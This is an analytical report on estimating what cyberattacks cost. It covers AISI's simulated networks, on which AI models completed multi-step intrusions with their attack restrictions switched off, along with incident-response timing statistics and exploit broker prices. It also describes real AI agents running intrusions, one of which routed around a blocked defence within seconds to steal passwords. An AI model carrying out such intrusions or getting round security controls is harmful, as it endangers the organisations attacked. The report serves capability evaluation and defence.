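The trial that has produced the most results for AI models is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, which include reconnaissance, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

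AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, or 2.5 eight-hour days, to complete the whole chain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate suite of narrow tasks, for which the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six tasks that take eight hours or more. The institute warns that its estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might work faster or slower than those it timed. Long tasks are the hardest to time, and the chain takes longer than any task in that suite.

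The simulation starts once the attacker has access to the network, so it leaves out delivery and much of weaponization, the phase that Google's experts judged to take the most work. The later phases also take much less work than in the historical attacks. Excluding SolarWinds, the experts' average for actions on objectives alone was about eight human-days, more than three times the estimate for AISI's entire network. One reason is that the network is small and deliberately vulnerable, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

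Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's April 2026 report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts. In July, The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* named OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the best performer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

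The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), working with AISI, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that month, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the network once in ten attempts and the strongest American models six or seven times.

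The 20-hour total for an expert averages about 37 minutes for each of the 32 steps, but the steps include jobs as different as reverse engineering a program and reading a list of machines. A model that completes 22 steps has therefore not necessarily done 69% of the work. The total also doesn't show which steps would take a human longest.

The points where models fail give some indication of which parts of an attack are difficult for them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that performance fell sharply in reverse engineering and in operations that required managing several processes at once. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that a stall might mean that the model lacks the skill for a particular step or that it can't sustain a long plan. These weaknesses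 need different tests, because a separate reverse-engineering task would detect only the first.

Researchers could also build a cost profile for a model directly. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and developers charge by the token. Since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* scores each milestone as the model reaches it, the tokens used between two milestones could measure cost as human-days do. Comparing the model's profile with a human one would require human times for the same milestones.

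### What a successful attack costs

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker keeps trying until one works, the expected cost of a success is:

cost per success = c / p

In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, Marcus Hutchins applied this to Mythos Preview. He stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 and is not the Hutchins of the kill chain paper. AISI had allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. He estimated that these would cost between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how many the model read and how many it wrote, since written tokens cost more. With three successes in ten attempts, a full compromise costs about $8,000 to $42,000. He concluded that an attacker could easily hire several human operators for that money.

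The price per attempt is probably too high. Hutchins's range implies $25 to $125 per million tokens. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or about $0.85 per million. Mythos Preview was a more expensive model, but that is unlikely to explain a price at least 29 times as high. Hutchins appears to have priced every token as new, but an AI agent sends much of the same text back to the model at every step, and developers usually charge much less for repeated text.

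The success rate has also changed. At six successes in ten, each compromise would cost about $4,000 to $21,000 at Hutchins's prices. A human expert's 20 hours would cost $5,000 at the $2,000 a day used in the Google survey, or $500 at $200 a day. Whether people are cheaper than Mythos Preview therefore depends on the assumed wage and token price. Hutchins's conclusion holds for low-paid operators and full token prices, but if a run cost $500, each success would cost about $830, far less than the $5,000 for the better-paid expert.

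A low price per attempt does not make a successful attack cheap. The March report put a full attempt at about £65, but no public model could then complete the network, so repeated attempts would still have failed. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs only $1.19 per run but gets less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that was already behind the leading models.

The formula also counts only the tokens lost in a failed attempt. In a real network, the attempt might alert the victim. If R is the expected cost of detection per attempt, the cost per success becomes (c + R) / p. For example, if a run costs $100 and works half the time, a success costs $200 without defenders. If half of all runs lead to detection and each detection costs the attacker $20,000 in lost tools and access, R is $10,000 and a success costs $20,200. The attacker also may not get a second try at the same victim. The March report described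 the models' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect, so the cost of detection, which was absent from AISI's network, could have been much larger than the cost of tokens.

### A harder network

AISI has since built a harder simulation, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which performed best on the older network in July, failed every time.

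*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the median run of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Since every completed run succeeded, the cost of a success was close to the cost of a run. GPT-6.2 Astra's cost per success was about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest figure for Mythos Preview, even though GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a harder network, but much of the difference may come from how Hutchins priced tokens.

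Zero Energy also required the models to do original security research, form and test hypotheses, and build or repair their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. This is much closer to what Google's experts meant by weaponization. The result is evidence that AI can now do some of the work that is most expensive when people do it, for less than one day's pay for the expert in Google's survey. However, the medians cover whole runs and do not separate time spent developing tools from time spent using them.

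The network was still easier than many real ones. Its machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had switched off one of Windows' main safeguards because it did not work well in the simulation, and had disabled the models' restrictions on cyberattacks. The goal was also narrow, since the models had to recover one administrator's password data and did not have to find and remove a company's documents. Zorz also reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines, so the 15.4 hours exclude part of the break-in that AISI had meant to test.

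## Intrusion timings from incident response

After a serious break-in, organisations often hire outside specialists, called incident responders, to find out what happened and remove the intruders. Several incident response companies publish yearly statistics on how fast attackers moved. Unlike expert estimates and timed trials, these figures come from real attacks, but most of the timings begin only when the attacker gets in.

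### A timeline of one intrusion

In the hypothetical ransomware attack below, one criminal group breaks into a company and passes its access to another. The second group steals files, encrypts the company's machines and demands payment.

| Time | Event | Published timing |
|---|---|---|
| Day −60 | First group starts choosing targets and preparing tools | None |
| Day −10 | A software vendor releases a patch for a flaw | Time to exploit starts |
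| Day −3 | First group uses the flaw, against a different company | Time to exploit ends: 7 days |
| Day 0, 09:00 | First group enters this company | Hand-off, breakout, data-theft and dwell times start |
| Day 0, 09:01 | Its program installs the second group's tool | Hand-off time ends: 1 minute |
| Day 0, 11:00 | Someone in the second group starts work | None |
| Day 0, 11:30 | The second group reaches another machine | Breakout time ends: 2.5 hours |
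| Day 4 | The second group starts copying files | Time to data theft ends: 4 days |
| Day 6 | It encrypts the machines and leaves a ransom note | Dwell time ends: 6 days |
| Day 8 | The company removes the intruders | None |

No timing covers the 60 days of preparation. Time to exploit falls within that period, but it describes the flaw and would be seven days for every company the group attacked through it. The published figures therefore leave out nearly all of reconnaissance and weaponization, and they could be identical for a group that prepared for two days and one that prepared for two years. The Google experts surveyed by Rodriguez and colleagues attributed more than half of an average attack's cost to these two phases.

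Attackers may even be putting more effort into preparation. The American security company CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more intrusions in the year to June 2026, after a 27% rise the year before. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) attributes the slower growth to attackers investing more time and resources in complex campaigns. This is an interpretation, and nobody timed the preparation. If it is right, attackers are shifting some of their effort to a period that the published timings miss, and those timings cover only the part of an attack that is getting faster.

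### Dwell time

Dwell time is the time from the first compromise to its detection. *M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports that the median in Mandiant's investigations was 16 days in 2022 and 10 in 2023. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 11 days in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The 2025 median was 122 days for espionage and the same for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

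These figures reflect both how long attackers choose to stay and how long defenders take to notice them, and the balance depends on the type of attack. Ransomware groups have to announce themselves to get paid. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports that the attacker notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all cases. Dwell time in those cases measures how long the attackers took to finish. Spies try to stay hidden and continue until someone finds the intrusion, so dwell time in espionage better reflects how long defenders take to detect it.

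A change in the mix of cases can thus move the median even if attackers and defenders behave as they did before. Mandiant says the median rose to 14 days largely because of the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, twice the previous year's share, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Kutscher also attributes the rise to attackers getting better at evading defences. The median alone can't separate these explanations, and it covers only intrusions that somebody detected and asked Mandiant to investigate.

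Organisations that found the intrusion themselves did so in about nine days, while those that heard from outsiders had a median of 25 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Better monitoring may explain some of that gap, and some may exist because victims fail to find the stealthiest intrusions themselves.

Averages are even harder to interpret, because a few very long intrusions raise them sharply. *Know Your Attackers* gives an average dwell time of 95 days for CrowdStrike's 2019 cases, or about 60 days without the breaches that lasted more than a year. If those long breaches averaged 500 days, they would have made up only about 8% of the cases. Mandiant's average of 393 days for intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives spies lasting hidden access, therefore should not be compared with the company's 14-day median.

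Detection also doesn't end the intrusion. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes a September 2026 attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a volunteer-run non-profit. The institute detected the attack in 19 minutes, took 19 hours to begin responding and needed another nine hours to contain the attackers. The dwell time, as usually defined, was 19 minutes, but the attackers had more than a day before the institute shut them out.

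### Human-days in a 122-day intrusion

A long dwell time can involve very little work. For example, a spy might break into a company, find the files worth stealing and then return for an hour a week to copy new ones.

| Work | Calendar days | Human-days |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in and securing access | 2 | 2 |
| Finding the valuable files | 5 | 5 |
| Copying new files, one hour a week for 16 weeks | 112 | 2 |
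| Making a last copy and removing traces | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 122 | 12 |

The spy works on only about a fifth of the days, usually for an hour, and could run several such intrusions at once. Five people working full time on the same company over the same 122 days would each work about 87 days, for a total of 435 human-days, 36 times as many as the spy, but Mandiant would record the same dwell time for both intrusions.

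Mistaking dwell time for labour would badly distort a cost profile. If the lone spy had also spent 60 human-days on preparation, the 12 days of work from first access onwards would be 17% of the 72-day total. An analyst who entered the 122 days of dwell time instead would get 67%.

Mandiant's red teams, who attack clients' networks with permission, provide a rough check on how much active work an intrusion needs. They take five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, according to Kutscher's 2024 figures. If two people worked throughout, that would be 10 to 14 human-days. Red teams can then stop, whereas a spy has a reason to stay to collect whatever the victim produces next.

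In the North Korean cases, unlike the lone spy's, someone with a full-time job under a false name may well work all 87 days, but mostly on the employer's ordinary business. The two medians of 122 days could therefore represent very different amounts of labour, and much of the labour in the North Korean cases doesn't go into the attack.

### Hand-off time

Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and leave the rest of the attack to others. Mandiant measures the time between the first group gaining access and a second group gaining it. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a steady decline since 2023.

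The time fell by a factor of 1,300 because the two groups changed how they arrange the hand-off, not because they worked faster. Previously, the first group often broke in and then sold the access on an underground market. Now the two groups commonly agree beforehand, and the first group's program installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. The 22 seconds are mostly the time that installation takes. Finding a partner and agreeing on terms still takes effort, but it happens before the first access, and no published timing includes it.

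The second group may also take much longer than 22 seconds to act. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security describes, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. The group then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware.

Hand-offs occurred in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, so the 22-second figure applies to a minority of intrusions. It is good evidence that waiting for a buyer no longer delays this type of crime much. An evaluator interested in ransomware could reasonably give little weight to a model's ability to arrange the transfer itself. The figure does not measure what the first group spent to get in.

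### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system in the same network. CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018 and has published an average nearly every year since.

| Year of intrusions | Average breakout time | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 hour 58 minutes | All |
| 2018 | 4 hours 37 minutes | All |
| 2019 | About 9 hours | Not specified |
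| 2020 | 4 hours 28 minutes | Not specified |
| 2021 | 98 minutes | Criminals |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | Criminals |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | Criminals |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | Criminals |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | Criminals |

The 2017 average comes from CrowdStrike's first report on the measure and the 2018 average from TechTarget. Infosecurity Magazine's *Concern as Attacker “Breakout” Time Halves in 2020* gives the averages for 2019 and 2020. The averages for criminal attackers come from CrowdStrike for 2021 and 2022, CrowdStrike (2024) for 2023, Columbus for 2024 and CrowdStrike (2026) for 2025. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds.

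The series more than doubled between 2017 and 2018. SC Media reported that CrowdStrike attributed the increase to a larger number of slow attackers and to better security software on victims' machines. Russian groups then needed just under 19 minutes and Chinese groups more than four hours, while criminals were the slowest of the five categories. Because these differences are so large, an average over all attackers depends heavily on which attackers are in the sample.

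In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) calls the latest change a 65% increase in speed. This is correct, since 48 divided by 29 is about 1.65, but the time fell by 40%.

Breakout time accounts for little of an attacker's labour. One person working for the whole 29 minutes would use 6% of an eight-hour day, and the fall since 2021 saves that person 69 minutes, or about a seventh of a day. By comparison, Google's experts estimated that actions on objectives take about eight human-days, even excluding SolarWinds. A short breakout time matters because it gives defenders less time to react, which raises the attacker's chance of success, so it belongs with detection risk in a cost profile.

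CrowdStrike is moving away from breakout time as a measure, possibly because some attackers no longer need to move between machines. Its threat hunting report describes a group that tricked employees by telephone, took over their accounts and began stealing data from online services in under five minutes. That intrusion had no breakout time because there was no second machine to reach.

### Why breakout times fell

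In a February 2026 press release, CrowdStrike links the 29-minute average directly to AI, which it says "accelerated attacks". Its main supporting figure is an 89% increase in attacks by groups that use AI. Marcus Hutchins, writing for MalwareTech, objects that breakout times were already falling before generative AI was widely available, and that CrowdStrike has offered little evidence that AI caused the later falls.

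The graph Hutchins relies on begins in 2021, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The graph therefore shows only one annual change from before generative AI, a 14% fall between 2021 and 2022. The next three annual falls were 26%, 23% and 40%. From those numbers alone, CrowdStrike could argue that the decline sped up once criminals had chatbots.

The older figures support Hutchins more strongly. The average was about nine hours in 2019 and fell by 84% in the three years to 2022, then by 65% in the three years after that. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier averages may cover a broader set of attackers, but a large decline clearly happened without generative AI.

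Hutchins also argues that the usual routes from one infected machine to control of a network vary so little that an ordinary script could follow them. Most criminals, he says, had not bothered to write one because they were already succeeding. If he is right, attackers could easily have shortened the delay without AI.

The 89% figure measures the number of attacks, not their speed, so it does not show whether AI shortened breakout times. A group could use AI to write more convincing emails, attack twice as many companies and move through each network no faster than before. To show that AI shortened breakout times, CrowdStrike would have to compare similar groups with and without it. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Columbus reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in September 2026 that he had been wrong to call the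 27-second breakout machine speed, and that it was "human speed with better tools".

Between May and August 2026, CrowdStrike traced four attackers who used AI agents, systems that choose and carry out their own steps. One of the attackers compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. When a defence blocked an agent in one of these organisations' networks, the agent switched to another approach 29 seconds later and obtained protected passwords from a central server within another 17 minutes. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers estimates that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with dozens for a person. Also in 2026, Amazon recorded an agent completing an attack on a decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds.

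Such attacks are becoming more common, though the counts depend on the definition. Meyers reported that agents ran full intrusions within minutes in 26 cases over 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). By December, Kurtz put the AI-assisted share of attacks CrowdStrike tracks at almost half (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). AI can do much less than run the intrusion in an "assisted" attack, so that share is compatible with Hutchins's view that fully automated AI attacks were rare when he wrote.

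Hutchins therefore has the better case for the years up to 2025, but his argument does not hold for 2026, when agents were doing this work at a pace no person could match. Meyers agrees with him that the agents used known methods, only faster and in greater volume. Evaluators should therefore expect AI in this phase to increase the number of intrusions a group can run more than the range of networks it can enter.

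### From access to data theft

The time from first access to data theft covers more of an intrusion than breakout time does, because it includes finding something worth taking. *Today's Attack Trends* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, Unit 42, put the median at two days in 2023. According to Columbus, Unit 42 said for its 2026 report that the fastest cases took 72 minutes, four times faster than a year earlier, which implies nearly five hours the year before.

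The two-day figure is the median of all cases, while the 72-minute figure describes only the quickest, so the 40-fold difference between them does not show that attacks sped up by that much. In CrowdStrike's fastest example for 2025, data theft began within four minutes of first access.

Short timings reveal more about labour than long ones do, because the number of people multiplied by the elapsed time sets an upper limit on the work:

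human-days ≤ people × elapsed hours / 8

If five people worked throughout a 72-minute intrusion, they would put in six hours between them, or three-quarters of a human-day. The quickest thefts must therefore take little work between getting in and starting to copy data, unless the team is very large. Most of the work in these thefts must go into preparation or into what the criminals do with the data afterwards. The same calculation is almost useless for a 122-day intrusion, because five people could have put in anything from a few hours to several hundred human-days between them.

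### Time to exploit

Time to exploit comes closest to measuring preparation. Mandiant and its parent, Google, calculate it as the average time between the release of a patch for a flaw and the first known attack that exploits the flaw. If the attack comes before the patch, the time for that flaw is negative.

| Period | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020–early 2021 | 44 days |
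| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* gives the first three averages. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the 2023 average, and Help Net Security's later article gives the 2024 average. Kutscher gives the estimate for 2025.

The average combines zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, with n-days, which they first use afterwards. It can therefore be negative, as the figure of −7 days is, and it does not measure how long attackers need to write an exploit. Suppose attackers use zero-days 30 days before the patch on average and n-days 40 days after it. If the share of zero-days among exploited flaws rises from 60% to 70%, the average drops from −2 days to −9, although no attacker has become any faster.

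Something similar happened in the real data. Between 2020–early 2021 and 2021–2022, the average fell from 44 days to 32, yet Mandiant's researchers thought n-day timelines might have grown slightly. In 2023 the zero-day share rose from 62% to 70%, which helps explain the steep drop to five days. Attackers also became quicker with n-days that year. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that they used 12% of them within a day and 56% within a month. It adds that better detection of zero-days may account for part of the apparent change.

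The average is also sensitive to a few flaws. Of the 246 flaws in the 2021–2022 sample, seven (less than 3%) still had no patch. Mandiant cut off the count for those seven at the end of the year in question, and without that cut-off the average would have been 20 days, not 32. Google Cloud has also warned that first attacks often go undisclosed or unnoticed, in which case the true dates are earlier than the recorded ones.

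Other companies measure different intervals. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. That figure doesn't contradict Mandiant's −7, because the official listing may come well after the first attack. CrowdStrike described a 42% figure in two different ways in February 2026. Its press release says that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, while its blog post describes a 42% increase in the number of zero-days exploited before disclosure. Neither claim is safe to use until CrowdStrike clarifies which it meant.

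The quickest n-days are the useful part of this evidence for a cost profile. If an attacker learns of a flaw from its patch and uses it a day later, building the exploit took at most a day of elapsed time. In 2023, attackers used 12% of n-days within a day, or about five flaws out of 41. These cases show how quickly the fastest group in the world could exploit the easiest flaws, provided that nobody had known about them in advance. A gap of 40 days sets no useful limit, since the attacker may have spent most of it on other work. For zero-days, attackers found the flaw and built the exploit before the first attack, so the time to exploit includes none of that work.

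Even a very quick n-day attack may depend on someone else's labour. CrowdStrike's threat hunting report looks at flaws with published, working demonstration code. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed for these flaws came within 48 hours of the code's release. Whoever wrote the code had already done much of the weaponization, and the attackers only had to adapt it.

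## Market prices for exploits, access and tools

Incident responders cannot time most of the work behind a zero-day, but some of that work is for sale. A group that needs an exploit can write one or buy one, and the same goes for malicious software and for access to a victim's network. For a group with both options, the cost of a phase is roughly the lower of two figures:

phase cost = min(cost of making, price + cost of buying)

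Anyone who can buy at the market price need not spend more on the phase than that price plus the cost of finding a seller and testing the product. The price also matters to a group that writes its own exploits. If a buyer would pay $1 million for sole use of an exploit, the group gives up $1 million by using it in an attack, even if writing it took only a month.

The ceiling applies only to attackers that sellers will deal with. The best-known prices come from brokers, companies that buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Ransomware gangs usually can't buy from them and seldom need to. Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* quotes Lillian Ablon of RAND, an American research organisation, who says that criminals mostly use known flaws and that zero-days are a very small part of the black market. Brokers' prices are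 therefore evidence mainly about the costs of espionage.

### Price lists for zero-days

Zerodium was the first broker to publish a full price list, according to TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*. The table compares Zerodium's last known list with that of Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. Crowdfense's list dates from 2024 and was still current when TrendAI consulted it in April 2026. The Crowdfense price range for messaging apps comes from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. A "zero-click" exploit works without any action by the victim.

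| Target | Zerodium | Crowdfense |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click | $2 million | $5–7 million |
| Android phone, zero-click | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $1.5 million | $3–5 million |
| Windows, zero-click | $1 million | $1 million |
| Chrome browser | $500,000 | $1.5 million (desktop) |
| Common web servers | $200,000–500,000 | $500,000 |
| Business firewalls and routers | Not given | $75,000–100,000 |
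| Home routers | Not given | $50,000 |

Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reports that Advanced Security Solutions, a newer broker, opened in the United Arab Emirates in August 2025, offering up to $20 million for an exploit that could break into any smartphone through a text message.

Some of the variation in price probably reflects how difficult the target is to exploit. When Zerodium's price for Android exploits overtook its price for iPhone exploits in 2019, CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019) suggested that Android's security had improved, though it also pointed to the release of a new Android version.

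The low prices of firewall exploits may matter more to a cost profile than the high prices of phone exploits. TrendAI considers firewall exploits underpriced for the access they give, which makes them attractive to states. An iPhone exploit costs 50 to 70 times as much as one for a business firewall, but a spy who wants a company's files may do just as well with the firewall exploit. In that case, the cheapest branch of Schneier's attack tree that achieves the spy's goal would cost about $100,000.

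All these figures are the most a broker offers to pay a researcher. The attacker buys from the broker at a different price, which brokers rarely publish. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) separates such offers from confirmed sales and puts brokers' commissions at about 15 to 17%. Its distinction between offers and sales is sound, but its figures need some caution because AI agents compiled them from court records, leaks and news reports.

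Asking prices on criminal forums are even weaker evidence. EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities* describes an alleged Microsoft Outlook zero-day on sale for nearly $2 million, while Crowdfense offers $300,000 for an Outlook exploit. The seller may have had a much better exploit than the standard kind Crowdfense buys, or no exploit at all.

### The labour in an exploit

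The best evidence on what exploits cost to make comes from RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017). It uses the records of a group of exploit developers, given the pseudonym BUSBY, on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016.

For 159 of these, Ablon and Bogart could measure the time between finding the flaw and having a fully working exploit. The median was 22 days. Almost a third took a week or less, and 10% took more than 90 days. The records did not include the time spent looking for the flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked other teams, whose answers suggested that the search took about a month on average.

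They then estimated the labour cost. A developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about $210,000 with overheads, or $805 per working day.

| Work | Calendar days | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 | 21.45 | $17,300 |
| Developing the exploit | 22 | 15.73 | $12,700 |
| Total | 52 | 37.18 | $29,900 |

Ablon and Bogart report that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000. They conclude that labour accounts for less than half of the cost, and that scarcity and the exploit's value to the buyer account for most of it.

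That conclusion depends on two choices that make the labour estimate low. The first is using the median development time. A few exploits took more than a year, and Ablon and Bogart's chart implies a mean of at least about 40 days. An employer who pays for every exploit has to cover the mean. Using 40 days would raise the total to about $40,000 if developers worked throughout, but they may not have, because they sometimes put a difficult exploit aside for months.

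The other choice is to leave out searches that find nothing, as Ablon and Bogart acknowledge. Developers told them that a researcher might look for up to a month, give up, and pass the product to a colleague. If only a fraction q of month-long searches succeed, the working days per exploit become:

days = 21.45 / q + 15.73

If one search in four succeeds, an exploit takes about 102 working days and costs $82,000 in labour, well within the range of typical sale prices. Labour would account for the whole price if each success took between about two and five searches. Nobody recorded the real success rate, so labour could make up a third of a typical price or nearly all of it.

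Even the higher figure is too low to account for a price of $5 million, which would pay for about 6,200 working days at RAND's rate, or 24 developers for a year. Phone exploits need more work than most because they usually combine several flaws, but other things must also affect the price.

### Scarcity, secrecy and the risk of a patch

In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone exploits from $200,000 to $20 million, although phones had not become a hundred times harder to break into. SecurityWeek reports that the broker attributed the increase to high demand. Buyers can also offer very different prices for the same exploit. *Confirmed Historical Prices* records that in 2007 two US agencies offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 and $80,000 for the same Linux flaw, which he eventually sold for $50,000.

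Exclusivity raises the price because the seller gives up all other sales. On one criminal forum in 2024, an exploit for a business firewall cost about $30,000, or $60,000 for an exclusive sale. Developing the exploit took the same work in both cases, so at least half of the exclusive price was for exclusivity.

Secrecy, which keeps a flaw from being fixed, also seems to account for much of the price of a phone exploit. TrendAI runs the Pwn2Own contests, in which researchers break into products for prizes and the makers then fix the flaws. The 2023 contest offered $250,000 for taking over a phone, a twentieth or less of what Crowdfense offers for an iPhone exploit. The gap is much smaller for home routers, for which the contest offered up to $25,000 and Crowdfense offers $50,000. The comparison is imperfect because brokers often demand more of an exploit than a contest does, and contest winners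 also gain a reputation.

Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the sale at up to $4 million and the contractor's loss at $35 million, and reports that Williams had to forfeit $1.3 million. None of these figures is what the components cost to develop. Williams could profit at almost any price because he hadn't paid for their development, and the loss reflects what the contractor could have earned from its own customers.

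*Confirmed Historical Prices* divides the $1.3 million by eight and compares the result, about $162,000, with the broker's $20 million offer to show how far advertised prices exceed real ones. The gap is surely large, but this comparison exaggerates it, because the offer was for a complete way into a phone, while Williams sold components.

A buyer also has to consider how long the exploit will last. Ablon and Bogart estimate an average of 6.9 years from BUSBY's discovery of a flaw to its public disclosure. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.5 years and a quarter more than 9.5. If the risk is constant, as their model assumes, that average implies a 13% chance of losing the exploit in the first year. Their better-known figure is that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile in a typical year, but this is the median of yearly percentages that varied widely.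 The 13% figure is safer for someone buying a single exploit.

Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, though there seem to have been just five. If this holds more widely, bought exploits don't last as long as those developed in-house, and their prices understate the cost of equally durable access. A later RAND report for a US Marine Corps programme found that public data on exploit lifespans was limited in quantity and quality.

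Software changes can also break an exploit even if nobody has discovered the flaw. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that within 12 to 18 months of first use, keeping an exploit for the best-protected products working costs more than finding and developing it did. Williams's contracts are consistent with this, since they included periodic payments for continued support. Maintenance costs grow with the length of the campaign, not the number of victims, so a two-year espionage operation should carry more weaponization cost than a two-week one with the same exploit.

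How much an attacker spends on exploits depends partly on habit. According to DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, the American government favours expensive, stealthy zero-days in its procurement, while China keeps using exploits after they become n-days. Two states could therefore spend very different amounts on weaponization for similar operations.

### One exploit, many victims

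As in the invented campaign against ten companies, reusing an exploit shrinks weaponization's share of the cost, even when the exploit is very expensive. If an exploit costs $1 million and all the other work costs $50,000 per victim, weaponization's share is 95% for one victim, 50% for 20 and 9% for 200. TrendAI mentions campaigns in which attackers used a single firewall exploit against hundreds of organisations.

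Companies that sell spyware to governments set their prices in much the same way. A leaked 2016 price list from the Israeli company NSO Group, which *Confirmed Historical Prices* reproduces, includes a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 for the first ten phones. A hundred more cost $800,000. A customer with ten targets therefore paid $115,000 for each, and one with 110 paid about $17,700. Each of the hundred additional phones cost only $8,000, far below the cost of an iPhone exploit, because NSO could use the same exploits for all its customers.

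This works only if the exploit survives repeated use. Ablon told Dark Reading that the developers she and Bogart interviewed did not believe they had lost any exploits through customers' use. But those customers were probably careful and attacked few targets. A criminal who uses an exploit on thousands of companies gives defenders many more chances to notice it.

### Prices for other phases

Outside weaponization, prices usually cover several phases at once. The prices in the table come from *Confirmed Historical Prices*, except the mock attack's, which comes from Fortune (2026). FinSpy and Predator are spyware for governments, and i-Soon is a Chinese hacking contractor whose internal files leaked in 2024.

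| Product | Price | Main phases covered |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy control system for up to ten targets, 2013 | €120,000 | Command and control |
| FinSpy licence for one computer, 2013 | €2,340 | Installation |
| Option to make Predator persist on a phone | €3 million | Installation |
| Contents of one email inbox, i-Soon | $10,000–75,000 | All |
| Data from a Vietnamese ministry, i-Soon | $55,000 | All |
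| Authorised mock attack on a company | $30,000 | All |

Predator's €3 million option provides persistence, one of the skills that Rodriguez and colleagues found AI tests often overlook. A customer would be unlikely to pay that much if persistence were easy to add. But the price applies to phones, whose makers work hard to prevent it, and staying on an ordinary office computer may cost a small fraction of that.

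i-Soon, by contrast, charged a customer $55,000 for the result of an entire intrusion into a government ministry, about half the price of a single firewall exploit on Crowdfense's list. Either i-Soon did not need an expensive exploit or it spread the cost of one over many contracts.

Fortune's figure of $30,000 for a two-week mock attack is a useful check on labour costs. At the $2,000 a day used in the Google survey, that sum would pay for 15 human-days. However, the figure appears in an article about a start-up that sells an automated alternative, and the article gives no source for it.

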